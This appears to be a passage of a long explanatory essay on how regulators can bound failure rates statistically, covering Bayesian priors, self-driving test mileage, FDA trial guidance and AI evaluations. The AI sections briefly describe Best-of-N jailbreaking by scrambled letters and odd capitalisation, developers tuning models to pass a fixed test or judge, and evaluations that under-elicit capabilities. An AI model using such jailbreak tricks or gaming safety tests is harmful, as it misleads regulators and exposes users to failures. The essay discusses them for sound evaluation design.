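A confidence bound on a failure rate normally uses only the test results. A regulator often knows more, such as how engineers checked the design and how similar systems have performed. Littlewood and Strigini argued that most of the confidence in extremely reliable software has to come from such evidence. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test results, but it also lets an applicant substitute optimistic assumptions for testing.

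### The probability that a system is safe

A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes their beliefs about the system's failure rate before the test. They then use Bayes' theorem to give more weight to the rates that make the observed results more likely. The updated distribution, called the posterior, gives the probability that the system meets the threshold. The regulator approves the system if that probability is high enough, say 95%.

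An assessor might begin the 1,000-case test, with its 1% limit, by considering every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. The system would then have a 97% probability of meeting the limit after 4 failures and a 93% probability after 5. The regulator would approve at 4 failures and refuse at 5, as under the lower-bound rule.

The two methods agree here, but the Bayesian figure, unlike the classical 95%, is the probability that this particular system meets the limit. That figure is only as reliable as the prior. Even this uniform prior is not neutral, since it gives the system only a 1% chance of meeting the limit before the test.

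An optimistic prior can let a system pass with very little test evidence. Suppose a developer's prior gives the system a 94% chance of meeting the limit, which has the same effect as adding 279 failure-free cases to a calculation with the uniform prior. After 20 real cases without a failure, the probability rises to 95.1% and the system passes. With the uniform prior, the probability would be only 19%. If the system failed one of the 20 cases, its chance of meeting the limit under the developer's prior would still be 80%.

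### Committing to a partial belief

Few assessors have enough evidence to justify a complete distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference, which software reliability researchers introduced in 2011, asks for much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. The assessor states a belief that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.
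2. An analyst considers every prior that is consistent with this belief.
3. The analyst finds the prior that gives the lowest probability of meeting the threshold after the test, and the regulator uses that probability.

Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 trials and the system has not failed. The least favourable prior then puts 90% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% on a rate just above 1 in 1,000. Lowering the first rate would make a record without failures more likely, and raising the second would make it less likely, so either change would make the record stronger evidence that the system meets the limit.

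If 1,000 systems in these proportions were each tested 830 times, 828 of the 900 good ones and 44 of the 100 bad ones would have no failures. So 95% of the systems with no failures (828 of 872) would be good.

In general, let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let *p* be the limit. The number of failure-free trials needed for a 95% probability is

n = ln[19 · (1 − θ)/θ] / ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − p)].

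The 19 comes from the 95% probability, which means odds of 19 to 1. The table gives the results for ε = 1 in 10,000 and *p* = 1 in 1,000, with the classical bound for comparison.

| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 27,600 |
| 90% | 830 | 28,400 |
| 50% | 3,270 | 30,600 |
| 10% | 5,710 | 32,800 |
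| Classical bound, no prior | 2,995 | 4,740 |

Prior evidence shortens a failure-free test only if the assessor starts out more than about 56% confident that the system's failure rate is at or below a particular value. The method can't support a limit stricter than that value, however long the test. If the limit is only slightly looser, the test becomes longer even when the assessor starts with 90% confidence. For example, a limit of 1.2 in 10,000 would require about 37,400 failure-free trials instead of the classical 25,000.

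#### What one failure does

After a failure, the least favourable prior moves the 90% from 1 in 10,000 to the lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible. The table uses 1 in a million billion, which Zhao and colleagues use for self-driving cars, arguing that even perfect software can't prevent every catastrophic hardware failure. A system that good would practically never fail, so a single failure is strong evidence that this system is one of the bad ones.

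If the assessor could justify a minimum rate of 1 in 100,000 instead, the number of trials required would fall from 28,400 to about 5,400. The system needs more testing after a failure because the assessor's 90% confidence may have rested entirely on the possibility that the system was almost perfect, and the failure has ruled that out.

#### What the prior replaces

A system that fails just over once in 1,000 trials has a 44% chance of completing 830 trials without a failure, compared with the 5% that the lower-bound rule allows. The shorter test therefore doesn't limit the chance of approving a bad system to 5%, and relies on few bad systems being submitted. If half of the submitted systems were bad and the two failure rates stayed the same, 32% of the approved systems would fail more than once in 1,000 trials.

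Tetenov's reasoning also implies that the shorter test would deter the developer of a bad system only if the test cost more than 44% of the profit from approval.

So the 90% needs good evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similar systems that proved free of safety faults after long use, then lowering it somewhat in case the data are misleading. To show with 95% confidence that this share is at least 90%, a developer would need 29 similar systems, all free of safety faults. Each would also need about 30,000 failure-free uses to show a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. Few developers of a new technology have such a history. Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful about simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods.

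They warn against using a decline in how often human safety drivers take over from a self-driving car as evidence of safety. Drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily and sometimes miss a danger, and they may pay less attention as the software improves. Even if takeovers have declined, the latest update may have made the car worse.

### More miles as well as fewer

Zhao and colleagues consider the belief that self-driving cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident in this needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of RAND's 275 million, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. By the same formula, a single death would raise the requirement at 90% confidence to about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million under the classical method.

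The gap widens with more deaths. Zhao and colleagues consider a fleet with 43 deaths and a claim that its true rate is at most 8.72 deaths per billion miles, 20% below the human rate. Their method requires 79 billion miles, while a uniform prior requires 6.4 billion. They give 5 billion for the classical method, but 43 deaths over that distance would only make the estimated rate equal to the claimed rate. An exact 95% bound would need about 6.4 billion miles, the same as the uniform prior.

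Requiring 79 billion miles seems unreasonable, because the observed death rate would then be about one-sixteenth of the claimed rate. The method requires that many because the assessor has stated no beliefs about rates between "100 times safer than people" and the claimed rate. The least favourable prior leaves out these intermediate rates, although one of them would best explain the record. With that many deaths on record, an assessor should either state beliefs about the intermediate rates or use the classical bound.

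#### A new version or a new city

Developers change their software and take it to new places. Zhao and colleagues ask how much a safety record from city A should count in city B, given some confidence that the cars are at least as safe there. For example, the cars might have driven 69 million miles in A without a death, just enough for approval there, before moving to B. The same calculation applies to an old and a new version of the software.

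| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles needed in B without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt thus adds more than a quarter of the original test distance. Beyond a certain point, a longer perfect record in A even increases the distance needed in B, because such a record suggests that A is exceptionally easy for the cars and is therefore weaker evidence about B.

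### When tests may not be independent

All these calculations assume that one trial's result doesn't affect the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for doubt about this assumption by including a second unknown, the chance that a failure is immediately followed by another. If failures come in long runs, a system that fails too often overall may still produce a long record without failures.

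Return to the assessor with 90% confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and a limit of 1 in 1,000. Suppose they also see a 1% chance that failures cluster in this way. Under the least favourable prior, the probability that the system meets the limit first rises and then falls:

| Trials without a failure | Lowest probability of meeting the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1,010 | 95% |
| 4,400 | 98% |
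| 10,000 | 97% |
| 20,000 | 92% |
| 50,000 | 38% |

A system that fails once in 10,000 trials on average should fail about five times in 50,000. If it hasn't failed at all, the assessor has reason to suspect the test. The cases may have been too easy, or the software that grades the outputs may have missed the failures. More trials of the same kind can't show whether the test is at fault, but a check with deliberately planted failures could.

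The decline depends on the assessor's belief that even a good system has some faults. If the assessor were instead 90% confident that the system had no faults, the probability would keep rising, to about 99%. A few isolated failures can also help, because they show that failures don't all occur together and that the test can detect them. The probability can then approach 100%, though only after much more testing.

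Salako and Zhao give an example in which a small doubt about whether tests are independent greatly raises the upper bound on the failure rate. After 100,000 failure-free tests, the 99% bound is 4.7 in 100,000 if the tests are certain to be independent, but 1 in 10 if there is a 0.35% chance that they are positively correlated. Salako and Zhao describe the difference as four orders of magnitude, although the ratio is about 2,100.

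### Convenient priors and incomplete records

A prior chosen for mathematical convenience can add as much false confidence as one chosen out of optimism. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider software that must have a 99% probability of handling its next 46 demands without a failure. With a uniform prior, the software must first handle 4,602 demands without a failure to meet that requirement.

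They then keep only the probability that prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rates, and drop its exact shape. The least favourable prior that fits these three probabilities requires between 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where the ranges begin and end. Assuming the smooth curve had therefore reduced the required testing by at least 34,000 demands, although nobody had evidence for its shape.

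After one failure, the uniform prior requires 9,229 demands in total, and the conservative method requires between 52,000 and 63,000. Both totals count the failure and assume that the repair changed nothing. Starting again after the repair would take only another 4,602 demands with the uniform prior, so restarting is the more lenient choice, even though it looks strict. If the assessor's stated beliefs are too vague, one failure makes approval impossible, because no number of later successes can rule out a failure rate that is slightly too high.

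The level of detail in the record matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can make two kinds of mistake, stepping in unnecessarily or failing to step in when it should. Whether the record distinguishes between them makes no difference as long as the monitor makes no mistakes, but it can make an infinite difference after a single one.

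An assessor who knows only that the monitor made one mistake can regain 95% confidence through further successes, but one who knows that the mistake was a failure to step in may never regain it. This is because the assessor's stated belief allows for the possibility that good monitors' only mistakes are unnecessary interventions, in which case this monitor can't be good. If the assessor also has evidence that neither kind of mistake can be rarer than a certain minimum, confidence can recover, but very slowly. In one case, it takes about 10 trillion further decisions, a thousand times as many as when the assessor knows only that a mistake occurred.

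A developer whose record leaves out the type of failure would therefore face an easier test. A regulator can remove this advantage by requiring developers to report the type or, where it is unknown, by repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the lowest result.

### Earning wider use in stages

In a staged deployment, a regulator allows limited use first and expands it as the system's operating record grows. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper describes a proposal by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini to apply conservative Bayesian inference to each stage. The regulator asks how likely the next stage is to pass without a failure, rather than demanding proof of safety over the product's whole life.

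Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system has no dangerous faults and claims to know nothing else. The table uses a formula by Strigini and Povyakalo, which Salako and Muhammad generalise in a 2025 paper.

| Length of the next stage | Lowest probability that it passes without a failure |
|---|---|
| First stage, no record yet | 90% |
| Ten times the record so far | 92.7% |
| As long as the record so far | 97.4% |
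| One-tenth of the record so far | 99.6% |

A regulator who wants at least a 97% chance for each stage after the first can let total use double at each one. The first stage can't meet that standard because it relies only on the assessor's 90% confidence.

Staging limits how often people use a system before somebody notices a problem, but it doesn't make the system itself safer. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses and its operator needs ten days to discover the fault and withdraw it. In that time, it would fail about once at 100 uses a day and about 1,000 times at 100,000 uses a day. Staging protects people much less if a single failure could be catastrophic or if the harm takes years to appear.

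The risk of the early stage falls on the people who are there at the time. Passengers in a robotaxi pilot have chosen to ride, but pedestrians and other drivers have not chosen to be involved, and most of the people who benefit from the evidence live elsewhere. Later cities also bear some of the risk. If the regulator is only 80% sure that the cars will be as safe in a second city, its residents have to share the roads with them for another 170 million miles before the evidence is as strong as in the first.

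A regulator can make this fairer by using safety drivers at first, requiring the company to compensate anyone it injures, and giving the pilot city a say in the conditions. It also has to choose the location carefully, because quiet, sunny streets expose fewer people to harm, but a driving record from them is weaker evidence of safety in a busy or snowy city.

### FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials

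In drug trials, the earlier evidence is often data from other patients. In January 2026, FDA published nonbinding draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, on using Bayesian methods to draw a trial's main conclusion. The agency said in its announcement that the methods may be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, since there are fewer patients to enrol.

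One of the draft's examples is Rebyota, a transplant of gut bacteria that prevents a dangerous bowel infection from returning. The main analysis of its final trial formally included data from an earlier, smaller trial, and FDA approved it in 2022. For two diabetes drugs, supporting analyses used adult results to help assess the effect in children. FDA's reviewers accepted this because the disease has similar biological causes in both groups, although it progresses differently.

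Under the draft guidance, companies should set the criteria for success in advance. The guidance describes how the posterior distribution can help assess a drug, for instance through the probability that the drug's effect is greater than zero. It also covers a design's operating characteristics, such as how often the design would pass a useless drug. It separately discusses priors that contain little information, those that are deliberately sceptical and those built from earlier data, as well as ways to measure how much the prior affects the result. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, reads the draft as requiring companies to justify how they use earlier data and demonstrate that this will not bias the results.

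An invented example shows why the error rate still matters. A small trial finds a benefit two standard errors above zero. The company then runs a trial four times as large and must show a 97.5% probability that the drug works. If it counts only the large trial, the result must be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, which a useless drug reaches 2.5% of the time. If it also counts the earlier patients in full, the large trial's result only has to be 1.19 standard errors above zero, which a useless drug reaches 12% of the time.

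Companies tend to run large trials of drugs that did well in small ones, so many of the useless drugs that reach a large trial will have had a lucky early result. Counting each earlier patient as half a patient would lower the 12% to about 6%. For pancreatic cancer, 6% would still be far below the rate that Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated as best for patients.

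## Applying the rule to failure rates of AI systems

Testing a language model, an AI system that generates text in reply to a prompt, costs far less than enrolling patients or driving test cars. A developer can often run a 1,000-case test within an hour. It is harder to make sure that the resulting confidence bound is valid, because the calculation has four conditions:

- The evaluator has defined a failure clearly enough to count it.
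- The cases are independent draws from those the system will meet in use.
- Whoever labels the outputs as failures or successes does so correctly.
- The system that people use is the one the evaluator tested.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Judging whether a chatbot's reply contains dangerous medical advice is harder than seeing whether a metal specimen broke at a given load, because it depends on a written standard that two doctors may apply differently. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI evaluations have no stable set of correct answers. Evaluators then ask whether the system does worse than the people or software it would replace. As in a non-inferiority trial, the result is only as reassuring as the existing practice, which in these cases nobody has formally certified.

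The evaluator also has to choose a unit for counting failures. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, might make an error in only 1 of every 10,000 steps. If errors are independent and any single error makes the task fail, about 10% of its 1,000-step tasks will fail. A limit on failures per use is therefore ambiguous unless the regulator specifies whether a use is a step, a reply or a whole task.

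*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which minor changes to a prompt's syntax made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. A test that uses a single phrasing of each request therefore measures the failure rate only for that phrasing. To estimate the failure rate in real use, the evaluator has to sample the phrasings that users choose, which the developer may know little about before launch.

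### Related prompts and small tests

Evaluators often write a few dozen prompts and generate variants of each. Suppose a test has 50 basic prompts with 20 variants each, and the system passes all 1,000. If variants of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, the 1,000 results, like repeated glucose readings from one person, amount to fewer than 1,000 independent cases.

| Correlation between variants of a prompt | Equivalent independent cases | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
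|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

With a limit of 1%, the system passes in the first two rows and fails in the others. The evaluator cannot estimate the correlation from a test without failures. Unless other data show that it is low, the cautious choice is to count the 50 basic prompts as the cases.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating standard errors by cluster, treating related questions as a group. On some popular tests that ask several questions about the same passage, the correct standard error was more than three times the usual one. An evaluator would need nine times as many questions to make up for a threefold difference.

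Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples are approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that this makes the intervals from small tests too narrow. With no failures in 50 cases, the normal formula puts the upper bound on the failure rate at zero, while the exact bound is 5.8%. With one failure, the bounds are 5.3% and 9.1%, so a regulator with a 6% limit would approve the system using the normal bound but refuse it using the exact bound.

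### Users who look for failures

A failure-rate bound estimated from ordinary prompts doesn't apply to attackers, who choose prompts because they work. They can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, someone who made 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of persistence in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They submitted harmful requests repeatedly with random changes, such as scrambled letters and odd capitalisation. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, complied with 89% of the requests within 10,000 attempts per request.

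A regulator can still use the lower-bound rule if it treats each attacker as a case. Suppose 59 independently recruited attackers, all with the same time and tools, try to make the system fail and none succeeds. By the calculation used for reactor simulations, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such attackers would succeed. The bound does not cover attackers with more time or better tools, and it may not hold for long after release, because one successful attacker can publish the method.

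### Systems that keep changing

Lee and colleagues point out that many businesses build products on a language model that another company owns. The owner may update the model without notice, so the business cannot freeze the configuration it tested. A regulator could require the owner to keep the approved version available, or require a new test after each update. Either condition would have to cover the written instructions and software tools that the business adds to the model, since changing these can also alter the model's behaviour.

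Software is easy to retest, but reusing the same prompts makes the test less reliable each time. Suppose a system fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and the developer trains it to handle those 20. The new version may pass all 1,000 prompts while failing on nearly 2% of other prompts. An independent evaluator can avoid this by keeping the prompts secret and drawing new ones for each version.

Developers also try many versions before they release one. If they choose the version with the fewest failures and report that same result as its safety test, they have made repeated attempts without declaring them. They can avoid this by using one set of prompts to choose a version and a separate set to test only that version.

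### Correcting for an AI judge's mistakes

People can label a few hundred outputs, but labelling 100,000 would be slow and expensive, so developers often use a second language model instead. This AI judge will miss some failures and flag some good outputs, and a larger test doesn't correct either kind of error.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a way to use such a judge within a lower-bound rule. It works in three steps:

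1. People label a small random sample of outputs, and the judge labels the same sample. Comparing the labels gives estimates of the judge's catch rate *c* (the share of real failures it flags) and its false-alarm rate *f* (the share of good outputs it flags).
2. The judge alone labels a much larger sample.
3. An analyst converts the limit on real failures into a limit on flagged outputs, then tightens it to allow for the uncertainty in both samples.

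If *L* is the limit on the true failure rate, a system exactly at the limit would have a flagged share of

J = f + (c − f) · L.

The pass mark at 95% confidence is

J − 1.645 · √[ J(1 − J)/N + L² · c(1 − c)/n₁ + (1 − L)² · f(1 − f)/n₀ ],

where *N* is the number of outputs that only the judge labels, and *n₁* and *n₀* are the numbers of failures and good outputs in the human-labelled sample.

#### An example with a 25% limit

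Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 25% and the judge labels 10,000 outputs. The judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good outputs. It would flag 90% × 25% + 10% × 75% = 30% of the outputs from a system at the limit.

If the analyst knows the judge's error rates exactly, only the first term under the square root remains. The allowance is about 0.8 percentage points, and the system passes if the judge flags fewer than about 29.2% of outputs. If the analyst has estimated the rates from 25 failures and 75 good outputs, all three terms count:

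| Source of uncertainty | Term under the square root |
|---|---|
| 10,000 judged outputs | 0.000021 |
| Catch rate, estimated from 25 failures | 0.000225 |
| False-alarm rate, estimated from 75 good outputs | 0.000675 |
| Total | 0.000921 |

The square root of the total is about 3.0 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.645 gives an allowance of 5.0 points, which lowers the pass mark to about 25.0%.

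Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels. Having the judge label 100,000 outputs instead of 10,000 would raise the pass mark by less than 0.1 points. The next table gives the failure rate each pass mark implies after correcting for the judge's mistakes.

| Evidence | Flagged share must be below | Estimated failure rate must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's error rates known exactly | 29.2% | 24.1% |
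| Judge, with 400 human labels | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| Judge, with 100 human labels | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| 100 human labels and no judge | – | 17.9% |

With only 100 human labels, adding the 10,000 judged outputs loosens the requirement by less than one percentage point. A very safe system can have a better chance of passing without the judge. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge helps, which in this example requires a true failure rate above about 18%. Calculating the threshold directly from the two pass marks gives a figure nearer 14%, because their derivation uses a more generous pass mark for the human-only test than the procedure does.

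#### The experiments

Feng and colleagues tested the method on simulated labels, on two small models that classified toxic comments and hate speech, and on replies from the older chatbot Alpaca-7B in a safety dataset. They repeated each test 1,000 times with new samples. In their results, wrongful approvals stayed at about the intended 5%. Correct approvals were considerably more likely with reliable judges than with human labels alone, but often less likely with weak judges.

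Another method, prediction-powered inference, usually did better still. It starts with the failure rate in the small human-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flagging rates in the large and small samples. Feng and colleagues accept some loss of power because their method shows how good the judge is, which helps a developer choose one. A regulator that only wants fewer wrongful refusals has reason to prefer prediction-powered inference. Both methods did worse than a test in which the judge's error rates were known exactly.

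#### The limits of the guarantee

The paper's theorem allows a 5% chance of wrongful approval plus an error term, although the abstract describes the method as controlling wrongful approvals in finite samples. The error term depends on one over the square root of each sample size, so it shrinks as the samples grow, but the theorem doesn't specify its size. With only 25 labelled failures, it may not be negligible.

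An example from the paper's appendix shows how a small human-labelled sample can let a system pass when its failure rate is above the limit. A hate speech classifier was wrong 41% of the time, and the limit was 30%. In a sample of 25 posts, the judge appeared to catch every mistake and to raise a false alarm on 53% of correct answers. The analyst would therefore have expected the judge to flag 67% of answers from a classifier at the limit. The judge flagged only 45% in the large sample, so the classifier passed. In three other samples of 25, the same judge's estimated false-alarm rate was 0%, 8% and 16%.

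A simple check would have caught this mistake. If the judge flagged 53% of correct answers and every wrong one, it would have flagged at least 53% of all answers, but it flagged only 45%. Solving the formula for the classifier's failure rate therefore gives minus 17%. A regulator could reject any result that implies an impossible failure rate and ask for more human labels.

The problem is larger when the limit is strict. With a limit of 1%, the same judge would flag 10% of a perfect system's outputs and 10.8% of the outputs from a system at the limit. Even with unlimited judged outputs, people would have to label more than 3,700 good outputs before a perfect system had an even chance of passing. They would also struggle to measure the judge's catch rate, since 100 outputs from a system near the limit contain about one failure. They could instead check 299 outputs themselves, without the judge,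 and approve the system if none was a failure. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest exact binomial bounds as a future improvement.

The correction also assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent and that its error rates are the same in both samples. Those rates can change with the system under test. If a developer trains a model to satisfy a particular judge, the remaining failures will tend to be ones that judge misses. The human-labelled sample therefore has to come from the version submitted for approval. Feng and colleagues add that developers must choose the judge using separate data, for the same reason that they must not use the final test to choose a version.

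### A public limit and a calculated bound

Levy and Perl are more concerned with who sets the limit. They observe that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust but doesn't specify a maximum failure rate, and that other major frameworks don't either. They propose a two-stage certification procedure. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it covers, such as camera images with a stated amount of glare. The developer then uses a statistical tool to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than the limit.

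The first stage makes the value judgement public and keeps it separate from the measurement, much as Jeffrey wanted. Levy and Perl would require a new test whenever the system or its use changed materially. Their certificate would not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the stated range.

The second stage uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need no access to the system's internal workings. RoMA starts with one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many randomly altered copies. For each copy, it records the confidence score the system gave its highest-scoring wrong answer. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores and calculates the probability that an alteration would make the system fail. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

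#### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. They set the limit at one failure in a billion operating hours, as for aircraft, and divide it among causes such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. They report no test data, sample size or calculated bound for this example. Their conclusion describes the result as a concrete certificate, but elsewhere they call the example a proof of concept and leave certification of a real system to future work.

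A real attempt would run into the sample size first. Levy and Perl calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any quantity between 0 and 1. For a margin *t* at 99% confidence, it requires

n = ln(100) / (2t²)

independent inputs. If *t* is one in a billion, *n* is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. The exact binomial method needs about 4.6 × 10⁹ cases without a failure to support the same limit. At a million cases a second, the first test would take about 73,000 years and the second about 77 minutes, though somebody would still have to find 4.6 billion independent and realistic images.

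The gap is so large because Hoeffding's inequality does not use the fact that a very low failure rate varies little from sample to sample. Levy and Perl concede that the inequality is conservative and could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough. For a simple count of failures, the exact method avoids this problem without lowering the confidence level.

#### What the bound leaves out

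gRoMA tests only inputs that the system classified correctly before any alteration. If a braking system missed 5% of pedestrians in perfectly clear photographs, none of those failures would count. The result therefore measures how easily disturbances spoil a correct answer, and a regulator would need a separate bound on the failure rate without disturbances.

The assumption that scores follow a normal distribution is another weak point. RoMA checks it with a test that starts from the assumption that they do, so a small sample is likely to pass even if they don't. The sample also contains few scores from the far tail, where the failures are. Suppose 1 alteration in 10,000 blinds the camera. A sample of 1,000 would miss this 90% of the time, and the fitted curve might then give a failure rate of 1 in a billion when the true rate was 1 in 10,000. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling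 could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system.

Researchers have tested RoMA mainly at much higher failure rates. On small aviation networks, where exact calculation was possible, its results were within 1% of the true values. When researchers added single-character typing errors to a language model's input, the scores often failed the normality test, although two estimates of about 94% were within 0.17 percentage points of the true figures. That would be accurate enough for a limit of 10%, but it is little evidence of how well RoMA would work for a limit of one in a billion, because an error of 0.17 points is 1.7 million times as large as that limit.

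If the scores aren't normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs until they are, and declaring the rest uncertified. This makes the limits of the certificate clear. It also makes the certificate's coverage depend on the tool's requirements, although in their first stage the public authority decides which inputs to cover.

The example also mixes units, because its limit is per hour and the tool calculates a probability per input. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour. If failures were independent and each one mattered, a failure rate of one in a billion per picture would mean about one failure in 9,000 hours. In practice, consecutive pictures are alike, and a car may have time to brake after missing one or two. The developer would need a model of how missed pictures lead to collisions, and the certificate would depend on that model as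 well.

### From a failure rate to a number of failures

The harm done by a given failure rate depends on how much the system is used. About 30,000 test cases without a failure support an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate. A service that meets this limit and has 100 million uses a day could still fail 10,000 times a day.

| Failures a day at 100 million uses | Corresponding limit | Cases needed without a failure |
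|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

The regulator has to set the maximum failure rate based on both the harm of each failure and the expected number of uses. Ten thousand wrong film release dates a day may be tolerable, but 10,000 replies that encourage suicide would not be. Use can grow a hundredfold without any change to the system, so a limit meant to cap total harm has to become stricter as the service grows or trigger a new review at a stated size.

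Wide use also produces evidence. If reviewers check 1,000 random replies a day and find no failure in a year, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to about 1 in 120,000. That calculation assumes the system stayed the same all year, which few developers would want. The evidence also arrives too late to protect anyone the system harmed during that year.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

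Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures before release in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate how likely each prompt is to produce the harmful behaviour, even if that probability is tiny, whereas a pass-or-fail test records only whether a reply was harmful. They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to predict how the highest of these probabilities will rise with the number of prompts.

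The method assumes a particular shape for the upper tail, under which each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the negative logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. In the invented example below, a developer measures the first two rows and extrapolates the rest.

| Prompts | Highest probability of the behaviour | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 13.8 |
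| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 6.1 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | 2.7 |

If the developer sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 test prompts, they would almost certainly see no failure. But according to the forecast, among a million prompts, at least one would probably produce the behaviour about once in 15 tries.

Jones and colleagues report that they could forecast undesirable behaviour over up to 1,000 times more prompts than they had tested. The behaviours included help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts by the model to gain power. But the forecasts are extrapolations, and a new kind of prompt could be far more dangerous than any they tested.

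For a regulator, an alarming forecast is therefore more useful than a reassuring one. After an alarming forecast, the developer can investigate the worst prompts and repair the system before anyone is harmed. A reassuring forecast supports approval only as far as the regulator trusts the assumed shape of the tail, though the developer can partly check that assumption by running ten or a hundred times as many prompts.

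### Withholding answers during use

A system can also apply a version of the lower-bound rule while in use, releasing an answer only when the evidence shows that answers of that kind are safe enough. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) develops such a method for specialist models that a single organisation runs and keeps updating. In its main example, a hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail a rule-based check for wrong doses and similar errors.

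For each question, the method samples five answers and measures how much they agree. It tests 15 possible cut-offs for this agreement by keeping a running bet on each, similar to the e-values that Bates and colleagues propose for applicants. The stake grows when an answer above the cut-off passes the check and shrinks when one fails. Once the stake is large enough, the method treats the cut-off as safe. It uses the most permissive safe cut-off and withholds every answer below it. If no cut-off has qualified, it withholds everything.

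The hospital can monitor the record continuously because the bets remain valid no matter how often someone checks them. Under the theorem's assumptions, the share of released answers that fail stays below the 5% limit plus an allowance that shrinks as the system releases more answers. The share could therefore still exceed 5%, especially early on.

Khosravi and Huo replayed 480 streams of questions from eight specialist tests, including medicine, law and finance. The models failed on 5–34% of all questions, but the share of failures among released answers stayed within the limit in every stream. In the main comparison, with limits of 5–25%, the method released 29–72% of answers. It also stayed within the limit in 100 simulated runs based on models they retrained between rounds, which suggests that it still works after some updates.

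On deliberately difficult orderings of the questions, the method again never broke the limit, but its caution led it to withhold every answer in 9 of the 16 settings. According to the abstract, however, the method satisfied the limit in every setting without refusing everything.

The method also needs a check that is always right, so it does not yet work with an AI judge. If such a check can run before release, the hospital can block every answer that fails it. The betting method is more useful when the result arrives after release, or when the check is too expensive to run on every answer. Khosravi and Huo describe a variant for expensive checks. Either way, someone has to deal with the questions that the system leaves unanswered. If the hospital has no doctor free, each wrongful refusal leaves a patient without an answer.

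## Applying the rule to dangerous capabilities of AI models

Some AI models might help a person make a biological weapon, or might break into well-protected computer systems without human guidance. To get such a model approved under a lower-bound rule, its developer has to show that the upper confidence bound on the dangerous capability is below a limit.

Suppose a regulator will approve a model only if it can complete fewer than 20% of a certain kind of hacking task, and an evaluator tests it on 100 such tasks drawn at random. At 95% confidence, the model passes if it completes 13 or fewer, because a model with a true success rate of 20% would score that low in only 4.7% of tests. The arithmetic is the same as for failure rates, but a low score is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that the model can't do the tasks or that the evaluator didn't find out how to get it to do them.

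### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can during an evaluation. An evaluator can try different prompts, give the model software tools, let it make several attempts or train it further on similar tasks. People who misuse the model after release can do many of the same things, and they have more time.

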